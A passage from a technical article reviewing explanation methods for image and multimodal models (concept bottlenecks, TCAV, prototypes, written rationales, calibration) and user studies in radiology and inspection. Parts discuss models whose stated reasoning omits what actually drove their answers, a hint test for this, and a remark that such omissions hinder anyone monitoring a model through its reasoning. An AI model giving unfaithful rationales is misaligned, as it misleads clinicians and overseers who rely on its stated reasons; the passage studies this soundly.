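This also undermines edits. If the "curved beak" score actually tracks the species, f has learned to weigh it as evidence about the species. A birdwatcher who corrects the score by looking at the beak is then changing a number that measures something else. Saralajew and colleagues did not test edits directly, so it is unclear how much harm this does in practice.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept score to yes or no, which removes the second decimal. But when every image of a species has the same concept labels, the list of yeses and noes can still identify the species. Concept embedding models make the leak worse because they give each concept a list of numbers behind its visible score. The audit could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the scores that a user sees.

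Leaving relevant concepts off the list can sharply increase leakage, according to earlier work cited in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that some leakage may be necessary when the list is incomplete, since the model would otherwise lack the information to answer well. That is reasonable for someone who wants accurate labels, but less satisfactory for the radiologist, whose list of reasons would omit some of the real ones.

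### Finding concepts in a finished network

Concept bottleneck models need concepts at training time. To ask about a concept in a finished network, a user can apply TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. She collects films that show a chest drain and a random set of other films, records the network's features for each at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction v in which the classifier's "drain" score rises fastest is the concept activation vector. For any film with features a at that layer, the software computes

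S = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the pneumothorax score. S is positive if a small step towards "drain" would raise the score. The TCAV result is the share of pneumothorax films for which S is positive. It describes how the model treats a whole class of films, so it suits the head of department better than the radiologist with one film.

Here the user defines the concept through the examples she picks. If all her films with drains come from bedside machines, v may represent bedside films rather than drains. Repeating the fit with other random films guards against a chance result but not against this confusion. The network may also lack a direction that cleanly matches her concept. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the features of a standard network and got 9.3 percent of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4 percent for a concept bottleneck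 model.

Sparse autoencoders find the directions first and leave the naming until afterwards. The software expands the network's features a into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild a from z:

z = max(0, Wa + b), â = Dz

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ, where the first term favours accurate rebuilding and the second keeps most entries at zero. A person or a language model then looks at the images with the highest values for one entry and names what they share. The name can fit those images and still be wrong for the rest. For example, an entry named "chest drain" from its top 20 films might also respond, more weakly, to monitor leads and other thin bright lines. Because the rebuilding is never perfect, the network may also use information that no entry captures.

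### Showing similar images

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images, without naming the features they share. In the 2019 design by Chen and colleagues, the network stores several prototypes for each label, each holding the features of a patch from a training image. For a new photograph, it measures how closely any patch matches each prototype and uses a weighted sum of the matches to choose the label. The user sees the matching patches in pairs, such as a beak in the new photograph beside a beak from a training image.

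When an explanation shows matching image patches, the viewer has to decide what concept they share, and she may choose the wrong one. Two patches can match because of their colour or sharpness while she sees two similar beaks. The outline around a patch can also mislead her. Saralajew and colleagues note that features deep inside a network need not line up with the positions in the image where the software draws them.

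Nearest-neighbour explanations work with a model that has already been trained. The software searches the training images of the predicted class and displays those whose features are closest to the new image's. These examples can make an error look reasonable. If a model mistakes an oddly written 4 for a 6, the closest 6s are likely to be the odd ones that resemble a 4.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, chose the examples differently. They built a typical image P for each class by taking the median brightness of every pixel. They then used LIME and a related method to find the regions that mattered most for that class, and ranked each training image N by its distance from the typical image in those regions:

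L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one region and blanks out the rest. The three images with the lowest L serve as the explanation. These images were further from the new image than ordinary nearest neighbours were (6.87 versus 4.92) but closer to the typical image (4.14 versus 5.55).

In a test of this method, 98 English speakers judged a model's readings of handwritten numerals in Kannada, a southern Indian script they were not expected to know. Each person saw 36 numerals, half of them misread, with three examples chosen by one of the two methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct each reading was. People with the feature-guided examples rated misreadings 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for people with ordinary neighbours. The two groups rated correct readings almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The feature-guided group also judged more readings correctly (70 percent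 against 65) and was faster (12.9 seconds per reading against 15.7). The groups did not differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations.

The better examples helped people catch errors, although they did not seem more helpful. The examples also give little information about how the model reached its answer, because the ranking formula compares each candidate with the typical image of the class, not with the numeral in question. They work more like a reference chart for the label the model has chosen. However, the numerals were clean and centred, and the model misread half of those people saw, a far higher error rate than anybody would accept in a deployed model. Ford and Keane have not tested the method on natural photographs.

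### Do editable concepts improve decisions?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, showed concepts and edits to 705 people in two online experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct.

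One group worked without support, and another saw only the model's label. A third group also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for sparrows, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The last group could click the boxes to change them and see whether the label changed.

| Share of answers right | No support | Label only | Label and concepts | Editable concepts |
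|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly. With sparrows, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support (p = .016 and .005), while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group. Across all participants, then, the experiments show that people do better with a label and concepts than without support, but not that adding concepts to a label improves on the label alone.

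On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label (p = .047). Editable concepts brought no significant gain over the label. On sparrow photographs that the model got wrong, none of the differences was significant, and estimated accuracy was lower for all three supported groups than for people on their own. The benefit of support came from the photographs that the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74 percent without support to 85 percent with the label and about 90 percent with concepts.

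About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). People were more likely to change a concept when the detector had got it wrong, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Across the whole group, they changed 33 percent of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones.

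Bogani and colleagues conclude from a subgroup that editing can make a team more accurate than a label alone does. When they left out the people who never edited, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86 percent, significantly above the label-only group's 79 percent (p = .049). But the people who remained had selected themselves. Someone who bothers to click on boxes may also look harder at the bird, and the label-only group still included its less attentive members, because it had no boxes by which to identify them. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails. That is some evidence for their conclusion, but diligence may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. An experiment that required everyone in one group to check the concepts would be a better test.

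Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the results of the sparrow experiment for failing an attention check, 130 of them in the group without support and only 9 in the group with editable concepts. To even out the group sizes, they assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups rather than at random. They report that the results held for the 400 people assigned at random.

Some of the concept names were also wrong. Bogani and colleagues relabelled several concepts to make them easier to understand. According to their supplement, participants saw "crested head" for a detector trained on the label "brown crown", and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for one trained on "buff nape", the colour of the back of the neck. A participant who saw no crest and switched that box off was in effect telling the label predictor that the crown was not brown. For the emails, the detector for "attachment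 interaction" found only 7 percent of the test emails that had the feature, so a grey box there was almost no evidence that the feature was absent.

### Counting explanations that mislead

CONVAD gives factory inspectors a verdict on a photographed product, a heatmap and a ranked list of concepts such as "hole" or "uneven tone". A foundation model, Gemma 3, generated the concepts and labelled each training image with the ones it shows. Its labels matched those of human annotators 91.3 percent of the time on a sample of 400 images. But the prompt also stated whether the product was defective and what the defect was, so Gemma 3 could apply the label "hole" from that information alone, even if the hole wasn't visible. In roughly one case in ten, the part of the system that draws the heatmap determined the verdict, so the concepts don't explain it.

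Stropeni and colleagues showed 32 graduate students and researchers products with a system's prediction and explanation, and asked whether the prediction seemed correct and whether the explanation helped. They collected 582 responses on CONVAD and two systems that write sentences describing defects, Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT. An explanation counted as effective if the person found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and as misleading if they found it helpful but judged the prediction wrongly. In all other cases, it counted as useless.

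| | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| Misleading | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Useless | 23.5% | 27.6% | 48.4% |

Counting misleading explanations separately is a good idea, because a helpfulness rating would hide them. People rated Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's (59.2 percent versus 55.6 percent), yet those explanations accompanied wrong judgements almost four times as often.

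The measure also depends on how accurate each system is. If a participant accepted every prediction and found every explanation helpful, the misleading share would equal the system's error rate, whatever the explanations looked like. Stropeni and colleagues did not match the systems' error rates and mostly showed different images for each, so an unknown part of the gap may come from the predictions. Anomaly-OV also had no heatmap. A fairer comparison would pair different explanations with the same predictions and include a group that saw no explanation.

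### What a person can check by eye

People can check a concept if it refers to something visible in the image. Bogani and colleagues ensured this by keeping only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the sparrow. Inspectors and radiologists can't choose their images that way. When a system reports "striped chest" for a bird seen from behind, the user can't check the claim against the image.

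People must also agree on what a concept's name covers. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90 percent for the sparrows and 74 percent for the emails. "Striped chest" is less open to interpretation than "operational tone". A short list also helps, because six boxes are manageable but few people would go through 112 attributes for every photograph.

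Similar images help explain a result only if the viewer can tell which differences matter. Even someone who can't read the script can spot a missing stroke in a single numeral on a plain background. But two chest X-rays differ in posture, exposure and rib shape, and an untrained viewer would not know which of these differences to ignore. A radiologist would, so similar images may help radiologists more than they help patients who want to contest a result.

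Even when a concept is clearly present, the model may have based its score on something else. Anyone who can rerun the model can test this by covering the part the concept names and checking whether the score drops. When Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, the scores barely changed. If the score for "trigger guard" stays at 0.9 after the investigator blacks out the man's hand, she should disregard the name, even if she thinks she can see a trigger guard herself.

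## Explanations written by multimodal models

A multimodal model, which takes in images or video as well as text, can put the same claim into a sentence. For the street-camera frame, it might write that the man is holding a gun because a trigger guard is visible below his index finger. This is a written rationale, an explanation in ordinary language that a model produces with its answer. The investigator can check the frame for the finger and the guard below it. But "because" also implies that the model based its answer on the guard, and the investigator can't verify that by looking at the frame.

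### How a model writes its reasons

The model writes both the answer and the rationale one token at a time, so whatever it writes first can affect what follows. Call the image and question x, the answer a and the rationale r. If the model answers first, the probability of the whole output is

P(a, r | x) = P(a | x) × P(r | a, x)

The rationale depends on the answer here, but the answer can't depend on the rationale, because none of it existed when the model chose the answer. If the model reasons first, the order is reversed:

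P(r, a | x) = P(r | x) × P(a | r, x)

The written steps can now affect the answer, but they don't have to. The last factor still includes the image, so the image's features can push the model towards "gun" directly, regardless of what is written in the steps.

Ordinary training does not close this gap because it does not compare the rationale with the computation behind the answer. It rewards text that resembles what people write and, in later stages, text that people rate highly or that ends in the right answer. A model trained on thousands of radiology reports can therefore list the usual signs of a pneumothorax even when its answer depended on the chest drain in the film. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models' step-by-step reasoning is often unfaithful in this way.

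Asking a model for a step-by-step explanation does not guarantee that the steps will come before the answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) print GPT-4's output for a woman with a mass in her blind right eye and lesions in her liver and spine. When they asked for a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, GPT-4 named metastatic ocular melanoma in its opening lines and gave the reasons afterwards. When they asked only for a diagnosis, it went through the findings first and named the disease last.

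The step-by-step version also listed imaging findings under a heading, but the case description given to GPT-4 had already named all of them, so the list is no evidence that GPT-4 detected any of them in the scan. Under another heading, GPT-4 presented the removal of the eye as confirmation from pathology. According to the description, surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, but this gave no result.

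### Faithful reasons and correct descriptions

A faithful rationale can still be wrong about the image, and a rationale that describes the image correctly can be unfaithful. The film with the suspected pneumothorax can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Right about the film | Wrong about the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "There is a chest drain." The drain is there, and it drove the answer. | "The edge of the lung is visible." The model mistook a skin fold for the lung edge, and the fold drove the answer. |
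| **Not faithful** | "The edge of the lung is visible." It is, but the drain drove the answer. | "The heart is displaced." It isn't, and the drain drove the answer. |

The radiologist can catch both errors in the right-hand column by looking at the film. The unfaithful but correct sentence is harder to catch because it matches the film. Like the lung mark on the heatmap, it may help her with this patient. But if she concludes that the model recognises lung edges, she will expect too much of it on the next film, which shows a collapsed lung and no drain.

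Spitzer and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, and sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation.

### Changing the evidence

Testing whether a rationale is faithful requires changing the input and running the model again, most directly by covering the region that the rationale cites. Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, each version of the input needs several runs. In an invented example, a model reports a pneumothorax in 18 of 20 runs on the original film and cites the lung edge each time. It reports one in 17 of 20 runs with the lung edge covered, in 5 with a chest drain in the image covered, and in 18 with an equally large patch of shoulder covered. The model relies heavily on the drain and hardly at all on the lung edge, so its rationale is unfaithful. The earlier cautions about covering parts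 of an image still apply.

The tester can also read the new rationale. If the model still describes a lung edge after the tester has covered it, that description did not come from the covered part of the film. A tester can also alter the evidence rather than hide it. If the tester mirrors the film, the model should report a left-lung finding on the right. For video, the tester can freeze or blank out the seconds that the rationale cites, or play the clip backwards. If the reversed clip shows a hand opening a drawer and the model still describes the hand closing it, the model has not used the order of the frames.

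Withholding the image is a cruder test, but anyone with access to the model can do it. In the *Mirage* experiments, leading models described images they had not been given. Radiology studies from 2024 also suggest that models rely more on text than on images. According to AuntMinnie's news report *LLMs outperform medical student in solving imaging cases*, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul gave several models quiz cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models were about as accurate without the images as with them, and they did worse when the text was shorter. In *ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 46 of 106 musculoskeletal cases from text but only 9 from images, while a radiology resident got 43 right.

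These models are old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones. If a model gives the same answer and the same description without the picture, the description can't be based on the picture. A drop in accuracy without the picture shows only that the model used the picture for something, which may not be what the rationale mentions.

A misleading hint tests whether the rationale admits an influence that the tester knows about, because she put it there. She might add a false note to a normal film, such as "outside hospital reported pneumothorax", and count how many answers change. She then computes

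share admitted = changed answers whose rationale mentions the note / all changed answers

If the note changes 30 answers out of 100 and the rationales for 6 of those 30 mention it, the share that mention it is 20 percent. The other 24 rationales cite the film as the reason for an answer that the note produced. A model that ignores every hint can't be scored on this test, because it has no changed answers to count.

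Clinical notes can act as hints even when nobody intends to mislead. *Revolution or risk?*, a 2024 study of GPT-4V, found that the model's first diagnosis was right in 8.3 percent of cases without clinical context and 29.1 percent with it. The model's diagnoses followed the context more closely than the images. Radiologists use context as well. Sharma and colleagues collected spoken reasoning about chest X-rays and found that, for pneumothorax, readings that mentioned the patient's context agreed with the original hospital report 16 percentage points more often than readings that didn't. They suggest that the request for the X-ray often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. When they compared readings of the same image, for all conditions rather than pneumothorax alone, the difference was only 1.4 points, and context hurt nearly as often as it helped.

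So using the note is not a fault in itself. But the radiologist already has the note, and if the model repeats information from it as an imaging finding, she may mistake this for independent confirmation.

The test also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because they cannot see influences that the reasoning leaves out. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

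### Tying each sentence to a place

A developer can also require a model to point to the evidence for each sentence of its rationale, which is called grounding. The pointer is a box or point in an image, a timestamp in a video, or the supporting passage in a text. The reader then knows where to check each sentence and can easily spot any that lack a pointer.

The type of claim determines what kind of pointer to the evidence is useful. "The man puts the object in the drawer" describes an action, so it needs a start and an end time, because a single frame of a hand in a drawer could equally show him taking the object out. Those times can't be more precise than the spacing of the sampled frames. For "no fluid around the lung", the pointer has to cover the whole area where fluid would collect. For text, software can check that a quotation appears in the source, but a person still has to judge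 whether the passage supports the claim.

Grounding makes it quicker to check whether a rationale is factually right, but it does not make the rationale faithful, because the model generates the pointers the same way it generates the words. The model can choose an answer because of the drain and then draw an accurate box around the lung edge.

Models can also describe findings better than they locate them. Sharma and colleagues compared the reasoning of three models with that of radiologists on 300 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The radiologists' reasoning came from CheXthought, a collection of 103,592 spoken readings by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The readers talked through each X-ray while dragging a cursor over the areas they were considering, and software linked the cursor positions to their words. The models received the same images and outline for their reasoning.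 Three senior radiologists who had not contributed to the collection scored each text from 1 to 5 without being told its source.

| | Radiologists | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
| Reasons support conclusions | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Correct location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |

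GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were weakest on location, and they did worse on films with disease, where location matters more. GPT 5.2's location score fell from 4.20 on normal films to 3.42 on films with disease, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 4.07 to 2.96. The score for MedGemma 1.5, a model built for medicine, rose from 4.03 to 4.62. A rationale from either general model could therefore name a real abnormality but put it in the wrong lung.

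The scores measure how well the text fits the film and how coherent it is, but not how faithful it is, for either the models or the radiologists. The raters may also have recognised transcribed speech by its style, even with the names removed.

There is also no single correct rationale for a model to reproduce. The CheXthought readers agreed almost perfectly on whether a film showed a pneumothorax (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But when two of them read the same film, the average similarity of their reasoning was only 0.35 on a measure that compares meaning and not just wording. The areas they traced overlapped by 60 percent on average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these traces can't stand in for gaze, because a cursor records only what people deliberately point at.

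The traces are still useful for directing a model to relevant places in an image. When Sharma and colleagues gave a model the traces as a hint along with the image, it identified findings it had previously missed and invented significantly fewer findings. This result doesn't show how a model would perform alone, since an expert had already found the relevant places.

### Step-by-step rationales for 101 radiologists

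Spitzer and colleagues tested whether written rationales improve decisions. In late 2025, they recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, for an online experiment. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

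Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. The control group of 24 had no model support. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a standard output with a single diagnosis, a differential diagnosis that listed and discussed five candidates, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the outputs.

The group with step-by-step rationales was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the control group (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points above the standard-output group (0.3 to 14.2). The table also shows how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was right and differed when it was wrong. Where the table gives two figures, the first covers cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second covers cases where it was incorrect.

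| | Standard output | Five candidates | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Gain over no support, in points | 5.0 (p = .150) | 2.5 (p = .446) | 12.2 (p = .001) |
| Right diagnosis followed | 90.1%, 81.2% | 87.7%, 75.0% | 90.8%, 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis overridden | 75.0%, 69.4% | 36.7%, 20.0% | no such cases, 69.6% |

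Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release about the study, likewise reports that step-by-step explanations made doctors more likely to recognise errors. This is true compared with the list of five candidates, which radiologists followed far too often when its first entry was wrong, but not compared with the standard output. Radiologists overrode wrong advice about 70 percent of the time with the long rationale and 69 to 75 percent of the time without it.

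The difference between those two groups seems to come from the cases where GPT-4's advice was correct. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it explained step by step and in 15 when it gave the standard output, and radiologists followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often in the step-by-step group. Multiplying the two rates shows that radiologists followed correct advice in 73 to 75 of every 100 diagnoses in that group, compared with 61 to 68 in the standard group. That could account for the whole 7.2-point difference even if radiologists in the step-by-step group caught no more of GPT-4's errors.

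With step-by-step rationales, radiologists followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0 percent) than when it was right (90.8 percent). If they were checking the reasoning, a wrong explanation should also have made them more hesitant, although a radiologist may notice a bad reason and still agree with the diagnosis. The evidence on wrong advice is thin, because the step-by-step rate rests on only four cases, and they were not all the same cases that GPT-4 got wrong in the other formats.

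GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups. In that case, a format can raise accuracy just by making people agree with the machine more often, as with the expert who follows advice at random.

When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for decision time, the length of GPT-4's output and the length of the radiologists' answers, the format's advantage over the control group fell from 12.2 points to 4.6, and its advantage over the standard output fell to 2.5. These adjusted figures may understate the format's effect. If a rationale works by making radiologists look at the case for longer, controlling for time removes part of its real effect.

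After controlling for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step rationales as with the standard output (p = .016). This is the best evidence in the study that the format itself matters. But in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step and standard groups scored 94.0 and 89.6 percent, and the step-by-step rationale had no significant effect. The list of five candidates scored highest in those cases, at 95.8 percent. The percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, so this check could easily have missed a real difference.

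The standard output was more than a bare diagnosis. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version, and the printed example gives several findings to support its conclusion. The experiment therefore mainly compares a short rationale with a long one, rather than a rationale with none.

The cases were also unusually well suited to a model that reasons from text. They came from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series as those in the Yonsei study, where removing the images made little difference. When a description already mentions masses in the liver, much of a radiologist's work is done. In a reading room, she has to find the masses first, and a rationale that restates findings from the text would not help her do that.

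GPT-4 was already an old model at the time of the experiment, and newer ones read scans better. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which the most accurate model nearly matched a panel of radiologists. Many of the models still gave wrong findings with full confidence. The GPT-4 experiment can't show how radiologists respond to a wrong rationale from a model that is usually right.

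### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Taehee Lee, Jiyoung Song and colleagues looked more closely at wrong rationales. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a vendor's account of the study, says that they worked first unaided and then with one of two randomly assigned model set-ups, choosing from a list of diagnoses each time.

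GPT-5 was right in 76 percent of cases when given the clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, while GPT-4o was right in 27 percent when given the clinical details and the images themselves. AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the models also differed, so how much the descriptions contributed is unknown.

The team scored the quality of the rationales. Better rationales reduced the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but raised the odds that a reader would accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers accepted 30 percent of incorrect suggestions, for example, an odds ratio of 1.71 would raise that to about 42 percent.

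In one case, a woman with a mass in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lung, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted it. In another case, three of five readers had chosen the wrong diagnosis on their own. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5, and all five readers then got it right.

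Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were more confident readers, though the effect was smaller (0.80). Digital Health Insights reports a similar difference in dermatology, where explanations written by a language model often raised participants' confidence in wrong answers, but trained clinicians were much more resistant. Outside medicine, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones.

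The Seoul study did not randomly assign good rationales to cases, though. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier for a model to argue for, and readers are more likely to accept it even without an argument, so part of the 1.71 may reflect confusing cases rather than persuasive rationales. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to show different readers the same wrong diagnosis with a strong rationale, a weak one or none.

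## Confidence scores and handing doubtful cases to a person

A written rationale can make a wrong diagnosis sound convincing, but a hospital that keeps records can check the confidence score given with the diagnosis. If close to 91 percent of the films that scored about 0.91 showed a pneumothorax, the score is calibrated, and the radiologist can use it to decide how closely to examine each film. The hospital might also use it to decide which films she needs to see at all.

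### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts n answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose a model labels 100 images. It gives 60 of them a mean confidence of 0.95 and gets 80 percent of those right. It gives the other 40 a mean confidence of 0.65 and gets 60 percent right. Then

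ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. This model gets 72 of the 100 images right. If it reported 0.72 for every image, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the number which 28 answers were wrong. Testers therefore also report AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5.

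The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both properties. It can lead to a different conclusion than ECE. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* reported an ECE of 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3 on four blistering diseases of the mouth, but the models' Brier scores did not differ significantly.

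### Recalibration and unfamiliar images

Developers can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, turns a confidence p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer chooses the temperature T that best fits cases with known answers. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. In the example above, a T of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and 0.65 into 0.58, which cuts the ECE from 0.11 to about 0.02. Platt scaling works similarly but also fits a constant that shifts all the scores.

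Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found all eight overconfident. The largest Qwen3-VL model had a mean confidence of 0.95 but was right 65 percent of the time. When mid-sized models stated their confidence in words, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones.

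But rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer with a high confidence score still ranks above a right answer with a lower one. The AUROCs therefore did not change; one model's stayed at 0.60 on closed questions. Changing the order requires other information. When Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image, the AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average.

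The correction was fitted and tested on questions from the same collections. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) fitted a temperature on clean photographs of food and applied it to degraded ones. This worked for most kinds of damage. But in severe low light, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, fell from 99 percent to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, while its stated confidence stayed at 0.87. In that condition, the correction raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756.

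This happened because the model had been slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted T was 0.5, which pushes high scores higher. It turns 0.87 into about 0.98, whatever the photograph looks like. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, because no confidence threshold would have caught these failures.

### Confidence that models state in words

When asked how sure it is, a multimodal model writes a number the same way it writes the rest of its text, so training can teach it that "90" usually goes there. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4 percent of the wrist X-rays it read. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) attributes inflated confidence to the training that makes models follow instructions and please their users, though this training also raises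 accuracy.

Calibration differs a great deal between models of similar accuracy. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, put questions about images and videos to models of that year. These are the results on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 |
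| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 |

Xuan and colleagues credit o3's result to its training in reasoning with images. That may be right, but they had only two such models, both from OpenAI, and other differences in training could explain the result. Even o3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.242 on one set of visual mathematics problems. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.549 on the hardest video questions, which ask the model to apply what a video taught. o1's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.187 when it received mathematical functions as pictures instead of text.

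Calibration still varies among newer models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* asked each model the same questions 20 times and compared its stated confidence with the consistency of its answers. Consistency was better calibrated than the confidence stated the first time, with an expected calibration error of 0.119 versus 0.208 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.266 versus 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the confidence intervals overlapped for both models. Asking 20 times also takes 20 times as much computation, and a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

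The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better calibrated. Byun and colleagues found no reliable improvement with size in open models, but *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found one within the GPT-5 series on medical questions.

For some models, token probabilities are a better guide to whether an answer is right than the confidence the model states. Ferdous compared stated confidence with the average probability that Qwen2-VL-2B had assigned to the tokens of its answer. On photographs with severe motion blur, token probability had an AUROC of 0.96 for telling right answers from wrong, while stated confidence had 0.57. This result is based on only about seven wrong answers, and the same comparison on clean photographs is based on one. Many commercial providers do not reveal token probabilities.

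Training can improve a model's stated confidence. Carman (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, reports a method that reduces calibration error on medical image questions by 60 percent or more and, unlike rescaling, makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state separate confidence scores for its reading of the image and its reasoning.

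However, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the confidence stated by a model trained this way depends little on its written reasoning. They changed only the model's written description of an image, replacing it with a very different one. The stated confidence hardly moved in 82 to 90 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent for the same model before the training. Nor did confidence systematically fall when the models wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". The models still had access to the image, so they may have based their confidence on that, which would not be unreasonable. But an investigator who reads three self-corrections followed by "confidence: 9 out of 10" should not assume that the 9 reflects them.

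### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence score. The developer decides in advance how often the set may miss the right label.

The method starts with a calibration set, cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. For each case, the software computes a score that is high when the model did badly, commonly

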